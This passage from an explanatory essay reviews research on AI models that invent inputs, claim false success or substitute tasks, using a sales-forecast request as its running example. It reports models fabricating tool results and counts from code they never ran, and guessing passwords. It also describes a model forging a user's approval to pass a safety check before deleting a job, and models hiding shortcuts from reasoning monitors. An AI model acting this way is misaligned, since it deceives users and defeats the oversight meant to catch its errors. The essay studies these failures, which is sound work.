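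Mehta argues that such shared misreadings explain most silent failures, because the five failed fixes resemble one another. For GPT-5, the average overlap in their text was 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.01 for fixes to different bugs. But any two attempts at the same bug tend to edit the same file, whether or not they misread the task. Across all 50 bugs, the average similarity of GPT-5's submissions was 0.29, so its repeated failures seem to have been no more alike than its work in general. The Astropy case is clear, but some of the other bugs may simply have been too hard. Some tests may also have accepted only one particular solution. We would expect to find any such tests among the eight bugs that every model failed on every attempt.

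Mehta tried two instructions to prevent misreadings. The first told the model to state its understanding of the bug before editing anything. With it, GPT-5's success rate went from 44.4% to 46.0% and Claude's from 65.2% to 64.8%. An agent that has misread a bug can describe its misreading fluently and then act on it. The second instruction told GPT-5 to write a failing test first. Its success rate was then 44.0%, though the number of bugs with five wrong submissions fell from 19 to 16.

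In a further experiment, Mehta fixed ten of the bugs before giving the agents the original bug reports, so the right response was to change nothing. All four models edited the correct code in at least 60% of attempts. Only GPT-5 often recognized that no change was needed, doing so in 40% of its attempts. This resembles the captain's age problem, and the models have the same excuse, because a bug report implies that there is a bug.

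A sales forecast is harder to check than code, because no test can check next year's sales until the year is over. If a manager asks for a forecast five times and the chatbot treats the question as one about what drives sales, it may return a similar regression each time, which the manager could reasonably see as confirmation. Repeating the question is more likely to expose an invented input. If the replies assume different advertising budgets, their forecasts will differ, which gives the manager a reason to ask why, unless the manager looks only at the average.

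### Small changes to the question

Changing a question slightly can reveal errors that repeating it would miss. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) does both, using 544 questions that people find easy. The questions come in groups of four, an original and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants, they averaged 86%, and the best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92%.

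The lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that the new wording caused errors, because requiring several correct answers in a row lowers a score by itself. A model that is right 97% of the time, with random errors, would get four in a row right only 89% of the time. The questions are also harder for models than most easy questions, since Kelly and colleagues kept an original only if at least one of five recent models had got it wrong at least once in four tries.

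The result has limited bearing on forecasting. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, in tasks such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. The models also worked without tools, while a chatbot with a spreadsheet can run code. The category closest to a forecasting request has 52 questions with strict instructions that go against what a model would naturally write. A forecasting request may also go against what a model would naturally do if it tends to run a regression whenever it sees several columns.

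The figures show that current models nearly always do what a short, clear question asks. The high failure rates in the other tests come mostly from older or smaller models, or from tasks with something missing. The furniture manager's question is short but unclear, so the results for clear questions may not apply to it.

The manager could still test a close variant by deleting the website visits from the file and asking again. A forecast based only on the sales history would stay the same. If the 2026 figure changes, the original forecast depended on the visits column, and the manager can ask how many visits in 2026 it was based on.

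## Tests and field reports: what agents do when data are missing

The furniture manager can delete a column to see whether the forecast depended on it. Data also go missing by accident, when an upload fails, a website times out or the agent can't access a database. The agent can then report the gap or fill it with invented data. The evidence on which it does is better outside forecasting, where experimenters create the gap themselves and so know exactly what the agent never received.

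### Failures in plain view

In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 tasks that the model could not complete as asked. Each task consists of a user's request and the record of a tool that has just failed. Twenty tasks cover each of five kinds of failure: a source that the tool couldn't retrieve, a missing attachment, code that crashed, a denied permission, and data too old for the question. The model only writes the reply and doesn't choose the tool or try again, so the test isolates how honestly it reports a failure that it can see.

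If an attachment is missing, for example, the model may say so, ask for it again, or offer advice that doesn't depend on its contents, but it can't honestly summarize the file. Human annotators looked for two violations. A false success is an unsupported claim that a task, or a check on it, succeeded. A fabricated detail is a specific number, quotation or observation that requires evidence the model never received. Fabricated details include more than invented inputs, because numerical guesses count even when the model openly hedged them.

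Six models answered every task twice under each of three sets of instructions. The basic instructions were to give an accurate and helpful reply. The "transparency" version also prohibited unsupported claims and required the model to disclose the problem. The "evidence contract" required the model to reply under four headings: status, evidence, limitation and next action. The table shows how often each model falsely claimed success.

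| Model | Basic instructions | Transparency | Evidence contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 34.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25.0% | 5.5% | 2.0% |
| Nemotron Super 3 | 26.5% | 20.5% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 15.5% | 6.5% | 0.5% |
| Ministral 8B | 29.5% | 19.5% | 0.0% |
| All six | 22.8% | 9.3% | 0.8% |

The share of replies with fabricated details fell in the same way, from 28.3% to 14.3% and then 0.8%. The share that annotators rated useful rose from 74.9% under the basic instructions to 98.8% under the evidence contract.

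The rates under the basic instructions depend heavily on how the user asked. A fifth of the tasks had neutral wording, and the rest were split equally among four kinds of pressure from the user: an expected answer, an urgent deadline, a forced choice or a request to conceal the failure. For the first three models in the table, false successes were close to zero with neutral, urgent and expected-answer prompts, but reached 85% with forced choices. Those models averaged 28.5% over the five groups, so forced choices account for about three in five of their false successes. Nearly all the rest must have come from the prompts that asked for concealment, and a model that hides a failure at the user's request hasn't misled that user.

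Zhu and colleagues warn against attributing these differences to wording, because each kind of prompt was used with different tasks. For instance, plausible short answers may have been easier to produce for the forced-choice tasks.

On this evidence, a recent model given a neutral prompt such as "What will our sales be next year?" will usually admit it when it sees its data source fail. If a manager adds "just give me one number", the prompt becomes closer to a forced choice.

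The evidence contract looks very effective, but every task in the test was blocked, so the results don't show whether it would make a model deny successes when the tools work. The annotators could also recognize the contract from its four headings, and the study reports no check by a second annotator.

### Wrong values without an error message

A tool can fail without producing an error. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) tested six models on 24 multi-step tasks, such as booking travel, trading shares and managing files, with single faults planted in them. Three of the faults (a timeout, a tool that had disappeared and a renamed parameter) were loud, meaning that the agent received an error message. In the fourth, quiet fault, the tool appeared to work but returned a wrong value of the right type, such as a number off by 20% to 60% or a list with one item missing. Each fault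 occurred once, after which the tools worked normally.

Another model, which was not told whether there was a fault, judged from the agent's next words whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. Kraishan counted a recovery when the task ended in the same state as in the agent's run without a fault.

| Fault | Agent treated the result as a problem | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 63.3% |
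| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% |

Agents detected the three loud faults in 91.3% of trials overall. They detected wrong values in 58.8% of trials, but this overstates how well they recognized them, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong. If they would have raised the same false alarms anyway, the wrong value itself alerted them in only about 44% of the remaining trials. However, no agent could catch every wrong value. A fuel level above the tank's capacity is plainly impossible, but when a share price is 20% too high, the agent may have nothing to compare it with.

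Even without a fault, two runs of the same task by the same model ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, because the models' choices are partly random. Compared with that baseline, only the missing tool clearly reduced recovery. The recovery measure covers what the agent did to files, bookings and accounts but not what it told the user, so an agent that reads a wrong price and repeats it in its reply can still count as having recovered.

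After a faulty result, models with an extended reasoning phase changed their next action 10.4 percentage points more often than ordinary versions of the same models, but they treated the result as a problem 9.3 points less often. The second difference was clearest in Qwen3, one of the three model families.

Kraishan also told two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 to check after every tool call whether the result was what they expected. Detection of wrong values went from 60.6% to 59.6%. A general instruction had helped in Zhu and colleagues' test, where the model could already see the failure and only had to report it. In Kraishan's test, the model had to notice the fault first, during a longer task.

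The judge model's ratings matched a human's in 86% of the cases both rated, which is enough agreement to support the gap between loud and quiet faults but not small differences. An agent that noticed a fault but didn't report it also counts as having missed it, because the result for the user is the same.

An agent can also replace a visible error with a hidden one. If its code stops because the 2026 advertising figure is missing and the agent enters 100, nothing in the later steps marks that number as wrong.

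### Developers' tests of missing inputs

Some developers test for this before they release a model and publish the results in a system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks. *Honesty & Hallucinations* summarizes one such test from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic wrote 500 prompts that required a tool the model did not have, such as one for running code or querying a database. Another 500 referred to a missing attachment or contained an unfilled blank. The model passed if it did not make up what was missing.

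Claude Opus 4.6 passed on only 26.0% of the prompts that required an unavailable tool, and Opus 4.5 passed on 35.1%. Earlier models often wrote out a command and then a fake database result. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 passed on 61.8%. Mythos Preview passed on 84.8%, typically by stating that it lacked the tool and offering an alternative. Opus 4.7 passed on 89.5%, according to the news report *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026).

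The models did better on prompts with blanks or missing attachments. The best earlier model, Sonnet 4.6, passed on 80.8% of them and Mythos Preview on 93.8%. Mythos Preview still invented or misrepresented something on 31 of the 500 prompts.

These failure rates are far higher than the near-zero rates that Zhu and colleagues found with neutral prompts. The models differ, so the comparison is loose, but a gap is to be expected because Zhu and colleagues showed the model an error, whereas Anthropic's test has no tool that could return one. The model has to realize for itself that it can't do what the user asked.

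Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. A second model invented situations and played the user in about 4,100 sessions, and a judge model scored the transcripts. One score, "input hallucination", covers inventing or seriously misrepresenting the contents of files, tool outputs or the user's earlier messages. Another covers false claims that a task is complete, successful or verified. Mythos 5.1 did better than earlier Claude models on both, and significantly better on the first. Anthropic cautions that the absolute scores are hard to interpret because they reflect the scenarios it chose. The judge was Mythos 5, a close relative of the model under test, so it may share some of that model's blind spots.

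The same card describes an automated classifier that flagged episodes only when the model's final report clearly contradicted what the model had done. On a shared set of training tasks, the classifier flagged 0.59% of episodes for Opus 4.6 and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1.

In one test described in the card, Anthropic gave its models jobs on a simulated computer that opened with a login screen, but did not supply a password. All the models tried to guess the login details in every run, with combinations such as "admin" and "admin123". Anthropic found that some of its training tasks had the same defect and had rewarded guessing. A guessed password is an invented input, but it is less harmful than an invented advertising figure because the login screen rejects a wrong password at once, while a spreadsheet accepts any figure.

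### Invented results in longer jobs

In *VIDEE*, Lee, Ji and colleagues (2025) gave an agent ordinary work with nothing missing, unlike tests in which the designer decides what is missing. They ran ten sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using the now old model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In each session, the agent received 2,000 news articles, a request, and instructions to save its intermediate results. Four sessions had a single task, such as finding the people mentioned most often. The other six required a chain of steps, such as identifying the main people and organizations and then measuring the tone of every sentence about them.

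In three of those six sessions, the agent wrote the code, never ran it, and presented findings as though it had. In one of them, it produced a "Status Report" with made-up counts of 156 mentions of Anthony Fauci and 132 of Kamala Harris. The articles were available and the agent could count names, as it had successfully done in one of the single-task sessions, so the missing data were the results of the code it hadn't run.

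Lee and colleagues rated each session from 1 to 10 on criteria that included sound method, correct code and a readable report. The session with the invented counts scored 7.7, the highest of the six. The score was only a rough record of how the sessions varied, but it shows that otherwise competent work can rate well despite a fabricated number. A user who saw only the report would have had even less reason to doubt it.

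In another session, the agent more clearly substituted one task for another. While a long analysis ran in the background, the agent produced extra material, including a demonstration script that processed 50 articles. After the conversation exceeded the model's context window, the agent presented the demonstration's output in place of the full analysis and declared the task complete. The demonstration used real articles rather than invented data, but it covered only 2.5% of the collection.

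In a third session, the agent joined all the articles into one text and cut it off at a million characters, which left only 500 to 700 articles. The code ran without errors, and the user received no warning. A truncated sales history would likewise damage a forecast without alerting the user.

Lee and colleagues ran these ten sessions to show why analysts need a tool with more human control, which they then built. They had a reason to look for failures, and ten sessions are too few to estimate a failure rate. Their examples are still valuable because they had the code and the conversation as well as the final report, so they could tell which numbers did not come from any calculation.

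Anthropic found similar incidents when it monitored its own staff's use of a newer model, Fable 5.1. In one case, a safety check required the user's explicit approval before the model could delete a computing job to free up capacity. The user had sent an approval after the model mentioned the deletion, but the model gave the check a quotation that the user had never written. In another case, the model was counting consecutive alerts that no human had answered. It claimed that a user, whose name it had made up, had written "well done Claude!", and it reset the counter. Anthropic found the first kind of behaviour in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored and the second in fewer than 0.001%.

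*Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (2026), a page on an independent website, collects user complaints that the model invented output from tools that never ran. In one complaint, the agent started several commands at once, some were cancelled or seemed to return nothing, and the model made up the missing output and a user instruction. An empty result resembles Kraishan's quiet fault because the agent gets no error message.

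*Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Mythos 5, describes six recurring failures from 886 real sessions inside the company. They include presenting guesses as facts and skipping checks that would have taken almost no effort. Like the complaints, this list is good evidence that recent models still invent things in real work, but it can't be used to estimate how often.

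### What each percentage counts

The rates so far run from more than 70% to less than 0.01%, mostly because the researchers chose their cases in different ways.

| Source | Cases included | Meaning of the percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Tasks with a visible failure, most with pressure from the user | Replies that claim an unsupported success |
| Kraishan | Multi-step tasks with one planted fault, or none | Trials in which the agent treated a result as a problem |
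| *Honesty & Hallucinations* | Prompts that need a missing tool, file or detail | Replies that did not make it up |
| Anthropic, training | Training episodes, whether or not anything was missing | Final reports that clearly contradict the model's actions |
| Anthropic, staff use | Everyday work and some test sessions | Responses that automated monitoring flagged |
| Lee and colleagues | Six multi-step analyses with one old model | Sessions that reported results from code that never ran |

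Suppose one request in 100 runs into a missing file, and the model invents the contents in a quarter of those cases. A test using only missing files would give a rate of 25%, while a log of all requests would give 0.25%. Both figures would be correct, but their average would not be the rate for either set of requests.

How often a manager will receive an invented input depends on how often requests like the manager's lack something essential and how often the model then makes it up. These studies address only the second rate, and for gaps that differ from a missing advertising budget. The first rate could be high for forecasts from a regression, since the file will usually lack the predictors' future values.

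### Gaps that the user asks the model to fill

Users sometimes want gaps filled with estimates, a practice statisticians call imputation. If 50 of a hospital's 1,000 patient records lack a blood pressure reading, an analyst may estimate those readings from age, weight and other measurements rather than discard the records. The analyst knows which values are estimates, and can test the method by hiding some known readings and comparing them with the method's estimates.

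Mangussi, Pereira and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Missing Data Imputation*, ran this kind of test with five language models and six standard methods. They took 20 public datasets and nine synthetic ones, deleted 5%, 10% or 20% of the values, and had each method fill them in. To score the results, they used the typical error as a share of the column's range:

error = √(average of (estimate − true value)²) / (highest value − lowest value)

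If a company's advertising ranged from 60 to 120, an error of 0.20 would mean the estimates were typically off by about 12.

The table compares the two best language models with the two strongest standard methods, MICE and missForest. MICE predicts each column from the others and repeats this until the estimates settle. MissForest does something similar with decision trees. The figures for public data are averages over the three deletion rates.

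| Method | Public data, random gaps | Synthetic data, random gaps | Public data, high values missing more often | Synthetic data, high values missing more often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| MICE | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| missForest | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.43 |

The language models did better on public data, while MICE did better on synthetic data with random gaps. When high values were more likely to be missing from the synthetic data, the four methods performed almost equally well. The synthetic results varied a lot from one dataset to another, so MICE's lead on nine of them is only suggestive.

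Mangussi and colleagues chose the public datasets by asking Gemini to suggest some, so that the models would probably have been trained on them. The models may therefore have recalled some of the deleted values, as GPT-4o recalled published economic figures. They may also have used general knowledge, such as the fact that blood pressure tends to rise with age. The study can't separate recall from general knowledge, but neither was available for the synthetic columns, which had no real-world meaning. A private sales file falls in between, because its headers mean something but its numbers aren't in any model's training data.

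The prompt also prohibited code, long explanations and placeholders such as "?" for an unknown value, so a model that followed it could not decline to fill in a value. Mangussi and colleagues added these rules because some models had described or imitated a statistical method instead of filling in the table. If a model failed three times to return a complete table in the right format, the software used the column's average instead. GPT-4.1 Nano needed this fallback in 14.94% of cases on the synthetic data, while Gemini 3.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never needed it.

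The study treats the fallback rate as a measure of hallucination, which is misleading because the fallback catches replies in the wrong format. These include a table that leaves an unknown value blank, but not a complete, correctly formatted table of bad guesses.

Even good imputation would not give the furniture company its missing advertising figures, because every column is blank in the rows for 2026 and filling in the advertising would itself be a forecast. If the file instead lacked advertising for one quarter of 2024, a model could estimate it from that quarter's sales, staff numbers and website visits, and from the quarters on either side.

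## Competing explanations, and the interventions that test them

Most of these failures could have more than one cause. When an agent types 100 as the furniture company's advertising for early 2026, it may not have learned that the number stands for money somebody has to decide to spend. Its training may have rewarded complete answers, or the code it learned from may nearly always have had a number at that point. Or the manager may have asked a vague question, and the model filled the gap with a sensible assumption it didn't state. The remedy depends on the cause, because a manager can fix a vague question but not a fault in training.

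| Possible cause | What should reduce substitution | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Models don't grasp what words and data refer to | An expert, or ordinary software, that chooses the method | Reliable answers to new problems with changed details |
| Training rewards any answer over "I can't tell" | Grading that penalizes wrong answers more than admissions of ignorance | No improvement when the grading changes |
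| Models follow the surrounding material | Training that pairs the same file with different questions | Answers that change with the question while the file stays the same |
| The request left too much open | A full specification, or a chance to ask | The same substitution after a full specification |

These causes can act together, and a remedy that works often fits more than one of them.

### Patterns without meaning

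Gary Smith, who ran the oil and bond test, blames how language models work. In Mind Matters, he compares them to data-mining software, which searches many variables for any that move together. The software has "no idea how the data relate to the real world", and its columns might as well have random characters for labels. The more variables it searches, the less likely a pattern it finds is to be useful.

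One of his examples is a forecasting rule based on Google searches for the word "debt", which researchers found were correlated with changes in the Dow Jones index of US shares. Over the seven years they studied, trading on this pattern would have returned 23.0% a year, compared with 2.2% for holding the shares. Over the next seven years it returned 2.81% a year, compared with 8.60% for holding the shares, so $100 invested using the rule would have grown to about $121 instead of about $178.

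Smith thinks that language models do the same with words. In his view, a bigger model finds more patterns but gets no better at relating words to the world, and training by human experts helps only with the prompts the experts anticipate. If he is right, a chatbot would treat the furniture company's advertising, staff and website visits as interchangeable columns of data, and could not know that a manager sets the advertising budget.

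Smith's argument also implies that models will fail when a familiar question changes slightly, but his own test shows how hard this is to establish. In Mind Matters' *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Inherently Frail and Unreliable*, he asked for a picture of a possum with five body parts labelled. GPT-5 got four of the five labels wrong. Gemini 3 labelled the parts correctly two days in a row, then failed when he asked for six labels, and again when he asked for a kangaroo or a rabbit. He concluded that Google had trained Gemini on his original question, but when he repeated that question, Gemini failed it too. He now accepts that random variation in the answers complicates such tests. Gemini may have been right only some of the time on all these prompts.

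Physics provides a much better test with changed details. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished research problems from specialists, each of which would take a world expert about a day or less. Many contributors altered a calculation from one of their recent papers so that nobody could guess the new answer from the old one. One problem moves a published calculation about black holes from five dimensions to four, so the solver has to adapt the equations and then solve them numerically.

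GPT-6 Astra, working alone with code and web search, solved 49 of the 50 problems. At first it seemed to have made several more errors, but the specialists re-examined those problems and found the mistakes in their own solutions. Chandra and colleagues ran each problem only once, and 49 out of 50 is compatible with a true success rate from about 89% to nearly 100%.

Smith's claim that language models are inherently unreliable is too strong for well-defined calculations. He could attribute Astra's results to memory, since it still solved 46 of these problems without web search, which suggests that it had memorized much of the literature. But recalling a formula isn't enough when a problem requires a version that nobody has published. Smith could still be right about a company's spreadsheet, where the difficulty is knowing what the columns mean and which calculation to do.

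### A point for every guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models make things up because developers grade them like students in an exam with no penalty for wrong answers. Three of the four researchers work at OpenAI. Their explanation does not depend on whether models understand anything.

The errors begin in the first stage of training, when a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so the model can't work them out from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A furniture company's advertising budget for 2026 appears in no training text.

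Later training could teach the model to admit what it doesn't know, but the usual scoring discourages this. A wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, so guessing can't lower a model's score. Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions and both know the answers to 60. One writes "I don't know" for the other 40 and scores 60. The other guesses, gets four of the 40 right and scores 64, so it ranks higher despite giving 36 false answers.

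Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some level t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs

t / (1 − t)

points. For an answer with probability p of being right, the expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point at a confidence level of 50% and 9 points at 90%. At 75% it is 3 points, although the paper prints 2. With a penalty of 1 point, the cautious model in the example still scores 60 and the guesser drops to 28.

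They also found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they checked give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gives partial credit, but may still score that response below a passable answer that contains made-up facts. Right-or-wrong grading gives no credit for a clarifying question either.

A forecasting test graded this way would reward inventing an advertising budget, because the resulting sales figure would sometimes be close enough to pass. Asking for the real budget would always score zero, but so would a regression that stops in 2025, because it contains no sales figure to grade. The incentive argument therefore explains invented inputs better than it explains a regression offered in place of a forecast, unless the grader also gives credit to replies that merely look complete.

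The argument consists of a proof about the best strategy and a survey of benchmarks. It does not show how much of the problem would disappear if developers changed the scoring. Measuring that would require training two copies of a model under different scoring rules and comparing them. Anthropic found that some of its training tasks had rewarded password guessing, which is more direct evidence that such incentives exist. But Claude Opus 4.7 invented far fewer results than Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's test with missing tools, so developers can evidently reduce the behaviour a great deal, whatever the popular benchmarks reward.

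Kalai and colleagues attribute some errors to a model that is poorly suited to the task, rather than to incentives. For example, DeepSeek-V3 said in ten trials that "DEEPSEEK" contains two or three Ds, while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

### The pull of the file

A chatbot that has learned to follow a table with a regression may run one for the furniture manager largely regardless of the question. In *Forking paths in LLMs for data analysis*, a 2024 post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, Jessica describes a related fear of "lowest common denominator" analyses, in which the user pastes in data and a question and the model runs whatever method is most popular. A reader replied that a randomly chosen statistician would recommend a t-test, a standard comparison of two averages, so people have the same habit.

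The best support for this explanation is the controlled tests in which agents kept working after researchers replaced the task with "xxxx". The physics problems add examples from much stronger models. In one, the prompt specified the starting data for a calculation, but Claude Opus 5.5 found a relevant paper on the web and used the paper's starting data instead. Without web access, it used the data in the prompt. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 made a similar mistake on the black-hole problem by using formulas from the published paper that hold only in five dimensions.

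Each of those results comes from a single run, so the apparent effect of web access could be chance. Other errors occurred without a document that could explain them. When Chandra and colleagues switched off web search, Gemini, GLM and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash answered the same black-hole problem by calculating the lengths of shortest paths instead of the smallest areas of surfaces, which the problem required. GLM wrongly claimed, with and without web search, that another problem was equivalent to a different one, which comes close to openly stating that it had substituted the task.

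The explanation becomes very hard to refute if a supporter can say that these models were following papers they had memorized, because almost any mistake resembles something in the training data. The models may still have been following such papers.

Astra's results count against a strong version of this explanation, in which a model uses every number it is given. Chandra and colleagues gave the agents numerical values for irrelevant quantities as well as relevant ones, so that software could grade the answers. An agent that used them all would often have failed, but Astra hardly ever did. So a model can ignore surplus numbers when the question makes clear what to calculate. The manager's file also has surplus columns, but the manager's question is much less clear about what to calculate.

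### Gaps in the request

One explanation is that the question is underspecified. Anyone answering "What will our sales be next year?" has to decide whether "sales" means revenue or pieces of furniture, and whether "year" means the calendar year or the financial year. A model that picks revenue and the calendar year has done what a busy analyst would do, and its only mistake is not stating those choices. If so, a full specification should remove most of the problem, and a model given one should not need to substitute anything.

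Kalai and colleagues explicitly leave such cases out of their theory. They imagine a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about cellphones. The prompt and the reply don't reveal the misunderstanding, so a grader who sees only those can't penalize it.

This explanation can account for an answer about the wrong year, but not for a correlation from 2023 to 2025 or for a reply that calls an invented figure "planned advertising".

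The physics problems show how much detail a question can need before its answer can be checked. One contributor originally asked for the rate at which axions, hypothetical particles, turn into light inside a solid. The final version adds a formula for the material's response to the particles, four numerical constants and two possible masses for the axion. It also specifies the unit of the answer and the order of the two results. Two of the 50 prompts still left a convention open, and Chandra and colleagues accepted every convention that the agents had chosen. A sales manager can't accept whatever year a model chooses, because a forecast for the wrong year is no use for planning.

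Astra failed only one problem, which no other agent solved either. The task was to find an equation that produces a given curve, and the intended solution depends on some wordplay in the prompt. Chandra and colleagues kept the problem because researchers often have to work from slightly imprecise data.

The same model did much worse at office work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 scored highest, but their work met only 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee. The models generally did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, a month later, Hong (2026) reported results for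 six models, including the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI. None met the employee standard on any task.

One of Astra's mistakes resembles a substitution. While running a small experiment on other models, it set the limit on their output so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do, although they were a result of its own settings.

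We would expect these results, near-perfect physics and inadequate office work, if models do well when somebody else has defined the task. But the two studies differ in too many other ways to test this. The physics score is the share of problems with the right final answer, while Epoch's is the share of criteria met on much longer and more varied jobs. The physicists had to choose problems with answers that could be checked, which excluded most questions of judgment. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, so the remaining tasks were ones models had not yet mastered.

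More guidance did not always help. Fable 5.1 still produced a cluttered chart after Hong and colleagues gave it many examples of Epoch's graphic style. A controlled test would give one model both a short and a full version of the same task. The axion question exists in both versions, but Chandra and colleagues tested the agents only on the full one.

### Asking, abstaining and showing sources

Roig's experiment with office databases, where two added sentences made DeepSeek V3.1 much more successful, is closer to a controlled test of specification. But the instruction to answer 0 for a missing company both filled a gap in the request and made "there is nothing here" an acceptable answer, so the improvement also fits the incentive explanation. The Spanish regulator's comparison of prompts has a similar problem, because its longer prompt described the task more fully but also changed it.

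Vague requests don't seem to be the whole problem. If they were, models would ask more questions when asking is easy, but in tests by Liu and colleagues, agents given vague or contradictory tasks seldom asked any. The agents may not have noticed that the task was unclear, or their training may have taught them to continue without asking. Liu and colleagues also added a penalty to training, which made small models more sensitive to the task without any change to the request. This supports the second explanation, although the penalty didn't teach the models to ask.

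Ordinary software can ask the questions instead. Smith cites TurboTax, a US tax program that uses a language model to write its messages but relies on experts for the calculations and for deciding what to ask. Jessica imagines a similar assistant for statistics that follows fixed rules, asks multiple-choice questions about the user's goals and data, and recommends a method. For the furniture company, a short form could ask for the target, the period and any approved budget before the model sees the file. This would help even if Smith is right about what models understand. But neither writer gives figures for how well it works, and a model could still ignore what the manager enters.

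A model that can't get the missing information should decline to answer, and a prompt can encourage this. The four-heading format that Zhu and colleagues required nearly eliminated unsupported claims of success. But permission to decline may not be enough on its own. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

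Tests of abstention also need answerable questions, because otherwise a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Two of the problems that Astra missed without web search were solvable ones it had rejected as impossible. A business chatbot would make a similar mistake if it refused to forecast sales without an advertising budget when three years of sales figures were enough for a modest forecast.

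Kalai and colleagues suggest checking for both faults by asking the same questions at several confidence levels. At a level of 90%, more than nine in ten of the answers a model gives should be right. At 50%, it should answer more questions and make more mistakes. They don't report how any model performs on this test.

Requiring the model to restate the task made almost no difference in Mehta's test with software bugs. A restatement may be more useful to the person who made the request. If a chatbot began its reply with "I will identify what drives your sales", the manager could stop it there.

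The remaining safeguard is to trace every input to a source. The user can ask the model to list its sources, but that list may be as unreliable as the numbers, as it was with GPT-4 Turbo's inflation forecasts. Zhu and colleagues' format included a heading for evidence, but they tested it only along with the other headings, so its separate effect is unknown.

A program could do some of the checking. Each number in the forecasting code would need one of three labels: a cell in the file, a calculation from other labelled numbers, or "assumed". The program could compare each number with its cited cell, repeat the calculations, and copy every assumption into the reply. It would catch an advertising figure of 100 with a false cell reference, but not a genuine figure used for the wrong purpose, such as advertising for 2025 entered as the budget for 2026. We know of no published experiment that measures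 how much this checking improves forecasts.

### What a silent reply proves

A model may not mention that it has taken a shortcut. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Shortcuts that the model discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

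These comparisons assume that a model never reports a shortcut it didn't take. A model that leaves 11.2% of its shortcuts unmentioned is about nine times as likely to mention no shortcut when it took none as when it took one. For a model that leaves 36.4% unmentioned, the ratio is less than three, so a response that mentions no shortcut is weak evidence that this model did what the user asked.

The result concerns a model's private reasoning during training and may not hold for its final reply to a user. But it supports the general point behind the incentive argument, that models learn to do what the grading rewards. It also shows that the obvious remedy is risky, because a developer who penalized every admission of an invented input might get fewer admissions and just as many inventions. Dragan and Popa use this case to explain why Google does not penalize what its models write in their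 reasoning.

The furniture manager shouldn't conclude that the model made no assumptions just because its reply lists none. The KDnuggets test showed that a second session may not help much if the user only asks the model to verify the numbers. The manager needs to request evidence they can check against the file.

### The manager's request, rewritten

The original request was "What will our sales be next year?" A full specification for the same file could read:

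> Today is December 31, 2025. Forecast our company's total revenue, in thousands of US dollars, for each quarter of calendar year 2026 and for the whole year. For each, give an expected value and a range with an 80% chance of containing the result. The attached file has our quarterly revenue for 2023 to 2025 in the column "sales". We have no advertising budget for 2026. Don't use a 2026 value for advertising, staff or website visits unless you forecast it from the file and show how. List every number you used, with its cell, its calculation or the word "assumed". Then repeat the forecast as if today were March 31, 2025, using only the nine quarters up to that date, and report your average error for the rest of 2025. Do the same for a forecast that repeats the latest quarter. Don't explain past sales instead of forecasting. If the file isn't enough for a forecast, tell me what is missing and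 stop.

This request addresses several possible causes at once. It defines the target, rules out the most likely proxy task and allows the model not to answer. If it worked, the manager would have a better forecast but wouldn't know which sentence had improved it.

The manager can then make four checks on the reply.

| Check | What the manager looks for | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|---|
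| Target and date | Revenue for four quarters of 2026, in thousands of dollars | Roig found that a fuller request helped with database questions; Mehta found that restating the task barely helped with software bugs |
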